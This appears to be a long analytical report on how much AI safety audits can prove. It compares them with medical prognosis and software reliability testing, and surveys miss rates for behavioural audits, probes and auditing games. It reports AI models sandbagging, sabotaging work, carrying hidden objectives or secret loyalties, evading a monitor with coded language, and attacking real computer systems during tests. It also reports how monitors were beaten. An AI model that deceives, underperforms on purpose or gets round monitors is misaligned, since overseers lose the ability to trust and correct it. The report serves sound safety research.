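The number 299 also appears in a calculation that is easy to confuse with this one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer to keep the chance of certifying a model that answers 1% of such prompts harmfully below 5%. Those prompts all go to one model to test how often it misbehaves, so even a million of them would try the procedure on only one system.

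### Failures too rare to test for

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. Kaur asks how well a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, distinguishes a worse model from one that does harm half as often. If the worse model does harm on 1% of prompts, the clean result cuts the odds that the tester has that model by a factor of about 14. If it does harm on 0.1%, the clean result cuts those odds by only 23%. If it does harm on fewer than about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds.

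Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years. Repairing faults as they appear does not help much, because the remaining faults are the rare ones. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the fault history of one real program and found that the last fault they would need to fix to meet the target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

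Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But showing that the failures are independent would take the same impossibly long test. Suppose the versions really fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent when the system was a thousand times less reliable than they believed.

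Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has only even odds of lasting another *t*₀ hours. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe that many, unless they already had good reason to trust the program.

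Conventional engineers often have such reasons. They change a proven design a little at a time, keep it simple, and build parts to withstand more stress than they will meet. Littlewood and Strigini thought these reasons were much weaker for software, where a tiny change of input can produce a completely different output. A developer's good record adds only modest support. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which after ten successes still leaves one chance in twelve of failure. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers had no measure of how similar two programs were. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record and a long, clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

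This strengthens the objection that Feakins and colleagues make to safety cases that start with a finished model. If tests can't establish a very low failure rate, the missing confidence has to come from how the developer built the system, and a safety case that begins at deployment provides little evidence about that. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

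A developer would need about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe to support the limit of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch by observation alone. AI developers can run far more copies of a system than NASA could, and a million copies would accumulate Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about 14 months. But those hours count only if the test tasks resemble real use and somebody can recognise a failure, and both conditions are hard to meet for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

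Developers can sometimes show that a disaster is very unlikely by dividing it into steps. An AI agent that tries to set itself up on outside servers has to complete several stages in order, and testers can start it at each stage separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent that fails all ten tests at each of four stages could still have about a 9% chance of passing any one stage, but only about a 6 in 100,000 chance of passing all four in a row. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, these forty tests show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

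Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened up to that point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the audit doesn't check this. An agent that failed the test on purpose would violate the assumption.

Kaur suggests using sharper tests instead of longer ones. In an invented example, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If a model withstands one campaign by this team, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts for the same reduction. However, to learn that the red team breaks 90% of unsafe models, a developer has to give it unsafe models to break.

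### Where the dangerous reference systems come from

Measuring a test's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is another way to find out the right answer. For patients who stay on treatment, doctors can use the patient's condition after six or twelve months. With an AI system, there is no set time after which we can tell whether it was dangerous all along.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. In one of their cases, a model was trained to assess loan applications, with rewards for favouring certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor.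 It may have planned this, or it may only have picked up a habit that happened to be rewarded. In another case, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept to that identity under questioning. Although this looks like a lie, they think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself.

Researchers could label a model deceptive when its written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. They would then have no examples of deception that a model keeps out of its reasoning, which is the kind they most need to detect. Incidents from real use are no easier to label, because they usually have more possible explanations. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for using model organisms instead: the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown.

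### Do error rates on planted flaws carry over?

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that this practice rests on an unstated assumption that organisms are representative of deployed models. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Each organism has the flaw that its makers meant to give it.
2. In other respects, it resembles a model that somebody might deploy.
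3. A planted flaw is as easy to detect as the same flaw would be if it had arisen in ordinary training.
4. The collection covers the kinds of flaw that arise in practice, in roughly the right proportions.
5. People who test a real system have the same tools and information as those who tested the organisms.

If all five hold, the share of organisms a procedure misses is a fair estimate of the share of naturally dangerous systems it would miss.

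Researchers can check directly whether an organism has a simple flaw. In the main *AuditBench* collection, every organism showed its planted behaviour more often than the original model did. Confirming that an organism is scheming is much harder. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It probably does this by reflex, with no intention to mislead her. Researchers can also try to give a model a false belief by training it on documents that describe the false fact, but this works only some of the time, and they have to check the result with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. The first premise is therefore weakest for scheming, which is the flaw developers fear most.

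Training can also damage an organism in ways unrelated to its flaw. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions. On a scale where 100 means no different from the original model, these organisms averaged 86 for conversation quality and 47 for how natural their written reasoning looked. One gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Nobody would deploy such a model, and a tester who questions it learns little about how questioning would work on an undamaged model. Retraining the organisms with a gentler method repaired much of the damage.

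Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether planted flaws are unusually easy to find, in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods to plant each quirk and adjusted the training so that, within each group, the quirk appeared about equally often. If detection depended only on the quirk, a given tool should have found it about equally often in every version.

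One of the tools was an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe the first model's activations in words. An investigator using it found the right quirk in 41% of attempts on average. That figure fell to about 11% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, and to 16% when they trained fresh models on the quirky models' answers. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these drops.

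Behavioural tests have the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each model organism with various tools. Its average success rate ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how they had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess. The best tool overall was behavioural, and most of its advantage came from the organisms that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it.

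These results suggest that ordinary organisms make tests look better than they are, but organisms can also be too hard and make tests look worse. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general ability. Damage from training had apparently made the flaw harder to read. A developer can't tell whether to raise or lower a test's measured miss rate without knowing which effect is larger for that test.

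Coverage is a matter of judgement. Researchers thought of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, and a collection can't include a kind of flaw that nobody has imagined. Sheshadri and colleagues write that they don't know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing on many kinds of model. This is the old problem that we have no measure of how similar one program is to another.

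Testers of organisms also have advantages they would not have with a real system. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing the organism with the model it came from, but a developer who suspects a new frontier model usually has no clean version to compare it with. In *AuditBench*, there is always a planted behaviour to find, and the investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Before a deployment, the tester has to decide whether there is anything to find, and could not settle that by listing ten suspicions.

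Only the first premise holds up well, and only for simple flaws. A clean record on 59 organisms therefore limits the miss rate for organisms made in that way, but extending that limit to natural flaws requires judgement that no formula can replace. Organisms are better for disqualifying a test. If a procedure misses half of a varied collection of planted flaws, a developer would need a very good explanation before trusting it with natural ones. Better organisms would narrow the gap between planted and natural flaws. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding the harder, retrained kind to every collection, and Wang and colleagues limit the damage by blending the organism's weights with those of the original model.

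### The errors each field gets to see

Doctors and AI developers also learn about different mistakes after they have acted.

| Decision | In medicine | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the positive verdict and act | The patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether recovery was possible | Incidents may reveal that the system was dangerous |
| Hold back | The patient recovers or does not, and doctors can count the recoveries | Nobody learns whether the system would have been safe in use |

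In this respect, deploying a model is more like approving a drug than giving a prognosis. Kaur recalls that regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide led them to require trials large enough to support their conclusions. Regulators could learn from those errors because the harm became visible, but by then patients had already suffered it.

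A lack of incidents is weaker evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an observer who knows only that a model has gone six months without an incident should give even odds that it will go another six. Incident counts also include only the harm that somebody notices and traces to the model. A model that put subtle flaws into the code it wrote might cause years of damage that nobody counts.

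Even a complete record of incidents would not give the false-positive rate. In the example with 1,000 candidates, perfect monitoring would eventually show that 5 of the 725 deployed systems were dangerous. To calculate the 5% rate, the developer would also have to know that 95 of the 275 systems it held back were dangerous. The other 180 were safe, and users went without them unnecessarily, but a developer who never puts any of the 275 to use can't tell which ones they were. Limited release to monitored staff, which OpenAI tried with its long-running model, could show whether some of the held-back systems are safe, at lower risk than full deployment.

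## How often each kind of evidence misses a flawed model

Most of the known error rates for AI tests come from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. A test misses such a model when it finds nothing wrong. It raises a false alarm when it flags a sound model, and the developer loses time.

### Behavioural tests

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes an early set of simulated situations that OpenAI and Apollo Research built in 2025 to test for scheming. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, and found problems in several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But nobody knew in advance which models tended to scheme, so the results couldn't show how often the tests missed one that did.

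Developers now run much broader audits. In Anthropic's audit, an AI agent called Petri invents users, tools and emergencies for the model to deal with, then scores the transcripts. At the usual settings it produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. If none shows misbehaviour, the formula for a record without errors gives an upper limit on the model's rate of misbehaviour of about 0.14% of such conversations, or 0.43% if conversations with the same starting instruction count as one. Provided the scoring is accurate, that is good evidence against frequent misbehaviour in the situations the audit covers, but it provides no evidence about a situation that none of the 700 instructions resembles.

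In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this audit on an easy case. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They then gave a human auditor two hours with the audit's output for these three models and two benign versions, without saying which was which. The auditor identified all five correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

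The automated agent did much worse by itself. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the agent's summary or average scores. The agent had nearly always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many showing milder, unrelated misbehaviour. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the benign versions behaved worse than the Claude models that customers use, and that the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the benign versions had behaved better.

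Anthropic has also tested its audits on other planted flaws. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the audits had detected the flawed model in every exercise except the most recent. In that one, the model put bugs into code only in circumstances that did not arise during the audit, and the audit missed it. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour.

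The earlier record is less perfect than it sounds because it counts exercises, not models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 exercise in which the agent uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. One of the three it missed was quiet underperformance on research, which Anthropic considers relevant to its main risks. In another exercise, the audit rated four flawed versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their baselines, and a brief human review found serious deception in all four. The review also found milder problems in all four baselines, a side effect of how Anthropic had trained them. A developer who rejected every model with a worrying transcript would have rejected the baselines too.

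Behavioural tests can miss a planted flaw almost completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to be secretly loyal to one party in narrow circumstances. Auditors tried five fixed techniques, with 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of advance knowledge. They found nothing at the first three levels, even when they knew which circumstances would trigger the loyalty. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model was loyal to, but a developer who already knew that would have little need for the test. The same techniques raised no false alarms on three models without this training, so judging them by false alarms alone would have made them look excellent.

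Monitoring of real use is also behavioural evidence, and Anthropic has published figures for it. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning and answers, flagged all three of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs. It also flagged 72% of a set of reasoning passages by a model playing a misaligned character, and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. A separate system that monitors training caught about 90% of the reward hacks in a test set, where a reward hack means earning a high score without properly doing the task. Anthropic specifies in a corrected version of the document that this test covered one key component, not the full system.

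Anthropic filters flagged transcripts again before its staff look at about 50 a week, so staff may never see a transcript that was correctly flagged. To test one of these filters, the company inserted five incriminating transcripts into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the reviewers. One miss in five is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 66%.

Behavioural tests have also missed flaws that nobody planted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. When it built one,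 Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

### Probes and other interpretability tools

In its simplest form, a probe gives a text the score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and *w* and *b* are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples. The probe flags a text if the score exceeds a threshold. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which concerns probes for sabotage, the researchers take activations from six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the network, and leave the language model itself unchanged.

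How strongly a score below the threshold counts against deception depends on where the threshold is set. The usual measure of a probe's accuracy, the AUROC, does not reflect that choice. It is the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by AI agents. But with the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered the probe, it caught only 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something. At the 1% setting, it caught 18.9%. These percentages are consistent with the probe catching 21 and 7 of 37 such runs. When the researchers also included concealment and evasive answers, the probe caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

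Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high, because it applies to each turn. If turns were independent, an honest agent would trigger the probe at least once in 63% of 100-turn runs (1 − 0.99^100).

The researchers also tested the probe on a different model from the one that had done the falsifying. They replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and measured that model's activations. GLM-4.7-Flash may have recognised the falsification from the text, as a careful reader would. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a deceptive model's own activations would reveal its deception, and detecting deception that way is the main reason to include probes in a safety case.

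Interpretability tools can also help an investigator decide what to ask. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by giving their AI investigator one extra tool at a time and running it 16 times on each model with a planted behaviour. The investigator named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. Interpretability tools raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on those most strongly trained not to confess.

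The investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3% when it used one of the tools, which shifts a model's activations towards honesty. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false reports.

The interpretability tools sometimes made a large difference. One organism was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs without help. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable features, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. Another organism gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and none of the interpretability tools helped to expose it.

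Part of the explanation may be how much a model reveals about itself in conversation. In *Pando* (2026), researchers trained models to follow a known decision rule, showed an agent ten of a model's answers, and asked it to predict more. When the model explained its decisions honestly, the agent did at least as well without interpretability tools as with them. The tools helped only when they isolated the features the decision depended on.

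Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they planted biases in models that make clinical decisions. An auditor questioning a model could catch it much more easily if it mentioned the bias in its reasoning. All three interpretability tools helped the auditor detect racial bias, but one lowered the success rate for age bias by 21 percentage points. A single miss rate would therefore be a poor guide to how often such a tool misses a particular kind of bias.

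### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, in 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The model had learned to please the system that scored its answers during training. Szablewski and colleagues report that one way to discover this was to look at the features active inside the model. But the teams also had several other techniques and all worked on the same model, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals added. The test was still fairly demanding, because Anthropic had put more work into hiding this flaw than into hiding the flaws in its other major exercises up to April 2026.

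The UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), went much worse for the investigators. The planted flaw was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which could make a dangerous model look harmless in capability tests. A red team built two sandbaggers and three benign models, and gave some of them harmless oddities such as frequent double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to distinguish the sandbaggers from the benign models. They could read transcripts, prompt the models in various ways and probe their activations, but not train them.

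After the equivalent of four weeks' full-time work by one person, the team classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

The probes would have led to somewhat better answers. They correctly flagged deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also flagged some of the harmless oddities. The blue team found the scores hard to interpret and did not rely on them much.

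In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It now correctly judged Cedar to be flawed and one of the benign models to be benign, but its confidence that the other sandbagger was flawed fell to 49%, so it still got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues write that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate an error rate.

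The AI investigator in *AuditBench* avoids that problem because it can repeat the game hundreds of times. With its most successful tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue, it named the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs.

### What "nothing found" is worth

A red team's clean report is only as informative as the search behind it. The odds calculation for a passing system applies here too. If the team finds a real flaw with probability *d* and raises a false alarm with probability *f*, a clean report multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by

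(1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)

If a test has a detection rate *d* of 58% and no false alarms, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is flawed to 42% of what they were. If *d* is 22%, the average success rate on the hardest model organisms in *AuditBench*, the odds fall only to 78%.

False alarms make a clean report even less informative, and few studies measure them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers and either described its hidden quirk or concluded that there was none. The auditor correctly cleared an unmodified Llama model in 49% of attempts under one prompt and 53% under another. Under a third prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely cleared a quirk-free model. If the false-alarm rate *f* is 50%, a clean report from a team that finds 58% of flaws would reduce the odds that the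 model is flawed only to 84% of what they were.

A reader can't estimate *d* without knowing how hard the team searched. When Anthropic searched for cybersecurity incidents, it first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as severe. That result is much better evidence than a clean result from the first search would have been.

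Whether auditors catch a flawed model also depends on their access. In the sandbagging game, the blue team caught Cedar because it was allowed to train the models. In the secret loyalty experiments, auditors found nothing until someone told them who the beneficiary was.

The attacker's skill can completely change how reliable a monitor appears. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to the April update, the current monitor did well on 14 of 15 groups of attacks by a model and on roughly three-quarters of the strategies that took a person moderate effort, but it caught almost none of the attacks using the best human strategy. A test using only the attacks by a model would have made the monitor look very reliable.

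Reports describe effort in units that are hard to compare. Taylor and colleagues give person-hours, team size and permitted methods, while Treutlein and colleagues give the auditor's time (two hours) and the number of transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues let a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per investigation. Anthropic reports that METR's work on the monitor took three weeks and that the weaknesses METR found were less severe than those Anthropic already knew about.

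A model may have a low failure rate because the test scenarios were tailored to a different model. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science Blog that red-teamers often tailor scenarios to the models they are working on. If another model fails less often in the same scenarios, the red-teamers may not have found the version of those scenarios that would make it fail.

### The results side by side

The last column gives the highest miss rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes the flawed models, teams or runs are independent and doesn't account for how representative planted flaws are of natural ones.

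| Evidence | Flaw | Detected or missed | Sample | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: audit with human reader, Treutlein and colleagues | Overt sabotage | Detected all 3 | 3 flawed and 2 benign models | 63% |
| Behavioural: the same audit without the human | Overt sabotage | Detected 1, missed 2 | 3 flawed and 2 benign models | 98% |
| Behavioural: audit with brief human review, Anthropic | Deception and other misalignment | Detected all 4 | 4 flawed models and 4 baselines | 53% |
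| Behavioural: automated audit, Anthropic (2025) | Ten different quirks | Detected 7, missed 3 | 10 flawed models | 61% |
| Behavioural: latest audit exercise in the April update, Anthropic | Bugs inserted into code | Missed | 1 flawed model | 100% |
| Behavioural: fixed techniques, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* | Secret loyalty | Missed unless auditors knew the beneficiary | 30 responses per combination | 100% |
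| Interpretability: probe with 2% false alarms, *AgentDecept* | Falsification (not planted) | Detected 56.8% | Probably 37 deceptive runs | About 58% |
| Red team: human teams, Marks and colleagues (2025) | Hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams detected it | 1 flawed model | 75% of teams |
| Red team: human team, either phase, Taylor and colleagues (2025) | Sandbagging | Detected 1, missed 1 | 2 flawed and 3 benign models | 97% |
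| Red team: AI agent with best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 different behaviours | Detected in 58.0% of runs | 56 flawed models, 16 runs each | About 54% |

Most of the upper bounds are high because the samples are tiny. A test that catches three saboteurs out of three could still miss more than half of all such models. *AuditBench* has a reasonably large sample, but its bound is still high because the best tool failed in 42% of runs.

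The rows also measure different things. In *AuditBench*, an investigator fails by not naming the planted behaviour. In a real audit, an investigator who suspected the wrong flaw might still hold the model back, so the share of flawed models wrongly declared safe could be lower than 42%. To measure that share, researchers have to include benign models and ask for a verdict on every model, as Taylor and Treutlein and their colleagues did. Their final games together contained five flawed models and five benign ones.

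Nobody knows how often an audit misses flaws that arise naturally, because nobody has a complete list of them. The experiments with planted flaws don't give a miss rate for scheming either, because none of those flaws was a goal that a model had developed by itself and was strategically hiding. The experiments also didn't measure how often human red-teamers overlook a way past the safeguards against misuse. To measure that, researchers would have to plant weaknesses in the safeguards and count how many a team finds.

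### Would any test qualify as a guideline predictor?

A guideline predictor doesn't have to be perfect, because a second sign must confirm it. Malignant EEG patterns qualify as predictors even though their false positive rate is about 7% in ordinary hospital use.

To show a miss rate of at most 7%, a developer would need to run a test on 42 flawed models without missing one. No test in the table has a perfect record on more than four models. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on organisms that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, a miss rate of about 13%. On the hardest organisms, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer can't know which of these two groups a new model resembles.

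A predictor also has to work when different people use it. Treutlein and colleagues' good result depended on one expert, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. Another reader might have stopped at the agent's summary and missed two of the saboteurs.

Developers also tend to set thresholds to limit false alarms, as *AgentDecept* does. This makes sense for a monitor that would otherwise keep interrupting honest work. Doctors set theirs so that a patient who would recover almost never gets a poor prognosis, and they accept that a missing N20 identifies only about 40% of the patients who will do badly. A developer who followed their example would lower the probe's threshold until it missed almost no deceptive models, then count how many honest models still passed. A pass would then be strong evidence that a model is honest, even if only 40% of honest models passed.

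Taylor and colleagues tested one method that trains a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test in question, and the model's full performance always returned. Some benign models also improved, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. But if the method works on every sandbagger, a model that doesn't improve isn't sandbagging, which is what a developer needs to know before trusting a capability test.

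The evidence for the method is still limited. The final game had only two sandbaggers, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 78%, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this kind of planted underperformance may be unusually easy to undo. The blue team ran out of time before trying the method on the task where the second sandbagger was underperforming, though their later analysis suggests it would have caught the model. Researchers would need about 40 more sandbaggers, made in different ways, to find out whether the method misses as rarely as a malignant EEG misleads doctors.

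## When a second test adds information

Good prognostic signs rarely mislead doctors, but nobody has yet shown that an AI test misses flawed models as rarely. A developer would therefore have to combine several imperfect tests. A second test adds less information if it tends to miss the same flawed models as the first.

### What independence means here

Two tests are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a system is dangerous, the result of one tells us nothing about the result of the other. For dangerous systems, this means that

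P(A and B both pass it | dangerous) = P(A passes it | dangerous) × P(B passes it | dangerous)

where the bar stands for "given that the system is". The same has to hold for safe systems, but only the dangerous ones affect the false-positive rate.

The words "given that" matter because two good tests should usually agree. Suppose, as before, that 10% of candidate systems are dangerous and that a test passes 5% of the dangerous systems and 80% of the safe ones. A second, conditionally independent test with the same rates will pass 79% of the systems that passed the first test, but only 54% of those that failed it. The results are correlated because both tests respond to whether the system is dangerous. This correlation is not a problem unless the tests also tend to make the same mistakes.

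Using different methods or different people does not guarantee that two tests are independent. A doctor checks reflexes with a torch and brain activity with an EEG, but one sedative can make both results unfavourable. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, recall a study of how physicists had measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists all over the world checked one another's work and still overestimated the accuracy of their figures.

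Repeating a test is sometimes enough. If a laboratory measures an enzyme in the same blood sample twice, random measurement errors will differ between the two readings. But if burst red blood cells have raised the enzyme level in the sample, both readings will be too high.

Two tests can do better than independent tests if the second catches every dangerous system that the first misses. No dangerous system then passes both, even though each test alone passes 5% of them. To arrange this, the developer has to know what the first test is bad at. Doctors who worry about leftover sedatives, for example, can look at the N20, which common sedatives leave intact.

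### Two tests that each pass 5%

If two tests each pass 5% of dangerous systems and their errors are independent, both pass 0.25%, or one in 400. If the errors are correlated, the share is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the 5% and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the tests pass exactly the same dangerous systems.

| Correlation between errors | Dangerous systems that pass both tests | Share of the first test's misses that the second also misses |
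|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes a joint miss almost five times as common as it would be if the tests were independent. At 0.5, a pass on the second test cuts the odds of danger by a factor of only about 1.5 (80% divided by 53%), compared with 16 for an independent test. This assumes that the tests' errors on safe systems are independent.

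Correlation can also come from a condition that makes every test miss the same dangerous systems. Suppose each test misses 5% of dangerous systems, and that such a condition causes a tenth of those misses while the rest are independent. Then 0.5% of dangerous systems will pass however many tests the developer adds. Two tests together pass about 0.7% (0.5% plus 4.5% of 4.5%), and three pass about 0.5%. A tenth test would achieve almost nothing. If the tests were fully independent, the third would have lowered the rate from 0.25% to about 0.01%.

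*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out an extreme case from cryptography. Security software often needs to check that a large number is prime. One round of a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent rounds should reduce the error to 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. But a stray cosmic ray could flip a single bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the error the software was supposed to achieve. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this risk, but memory that detects and corrects flipped bits solves most of the problem.

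### Which tests have to agree

The arithmetic so far applies to two tests that the developer named in advance. A rule that accepts any two passes out of six is much weaker. Six tests form 15 pairs, and a dangerous system is declared safe if it passes both tests in any pair. The table assumes that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
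| One named test | 5% | 80% |
| Both of two named tests | 0.25% | 64% |
| Any two of six | 3.3% | 99.8% |
| Any four of six | 0.009% | 90% |
| All six | 1 in 64 million | 26% |

"Any two of six" is hardly better than a single test at stopping dangerous systems. A developer who ran six tests and reported the two best results would have the same error rate. "Any four of six" does better than two named tests on both measures, so the extra tests are worth having under a well-chosen rule. But with the shared cause from the earlier example, at least 0.5% of dangerous systems would pass under every rule in the table.

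The European guideline lets doctors act on any two of six signs. This is safer because most of the signs have lower false positive rates. If each sign had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, the rule would be wrong for about 0.15% of the patients who could recover.

### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether programmers who work separately make independent mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the output, had assumed that they do.

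*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote the versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

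The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, failed on all of those inputs too, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would most likely never have failed on the same input.

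About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Another possibility is that compilers and routine testing remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

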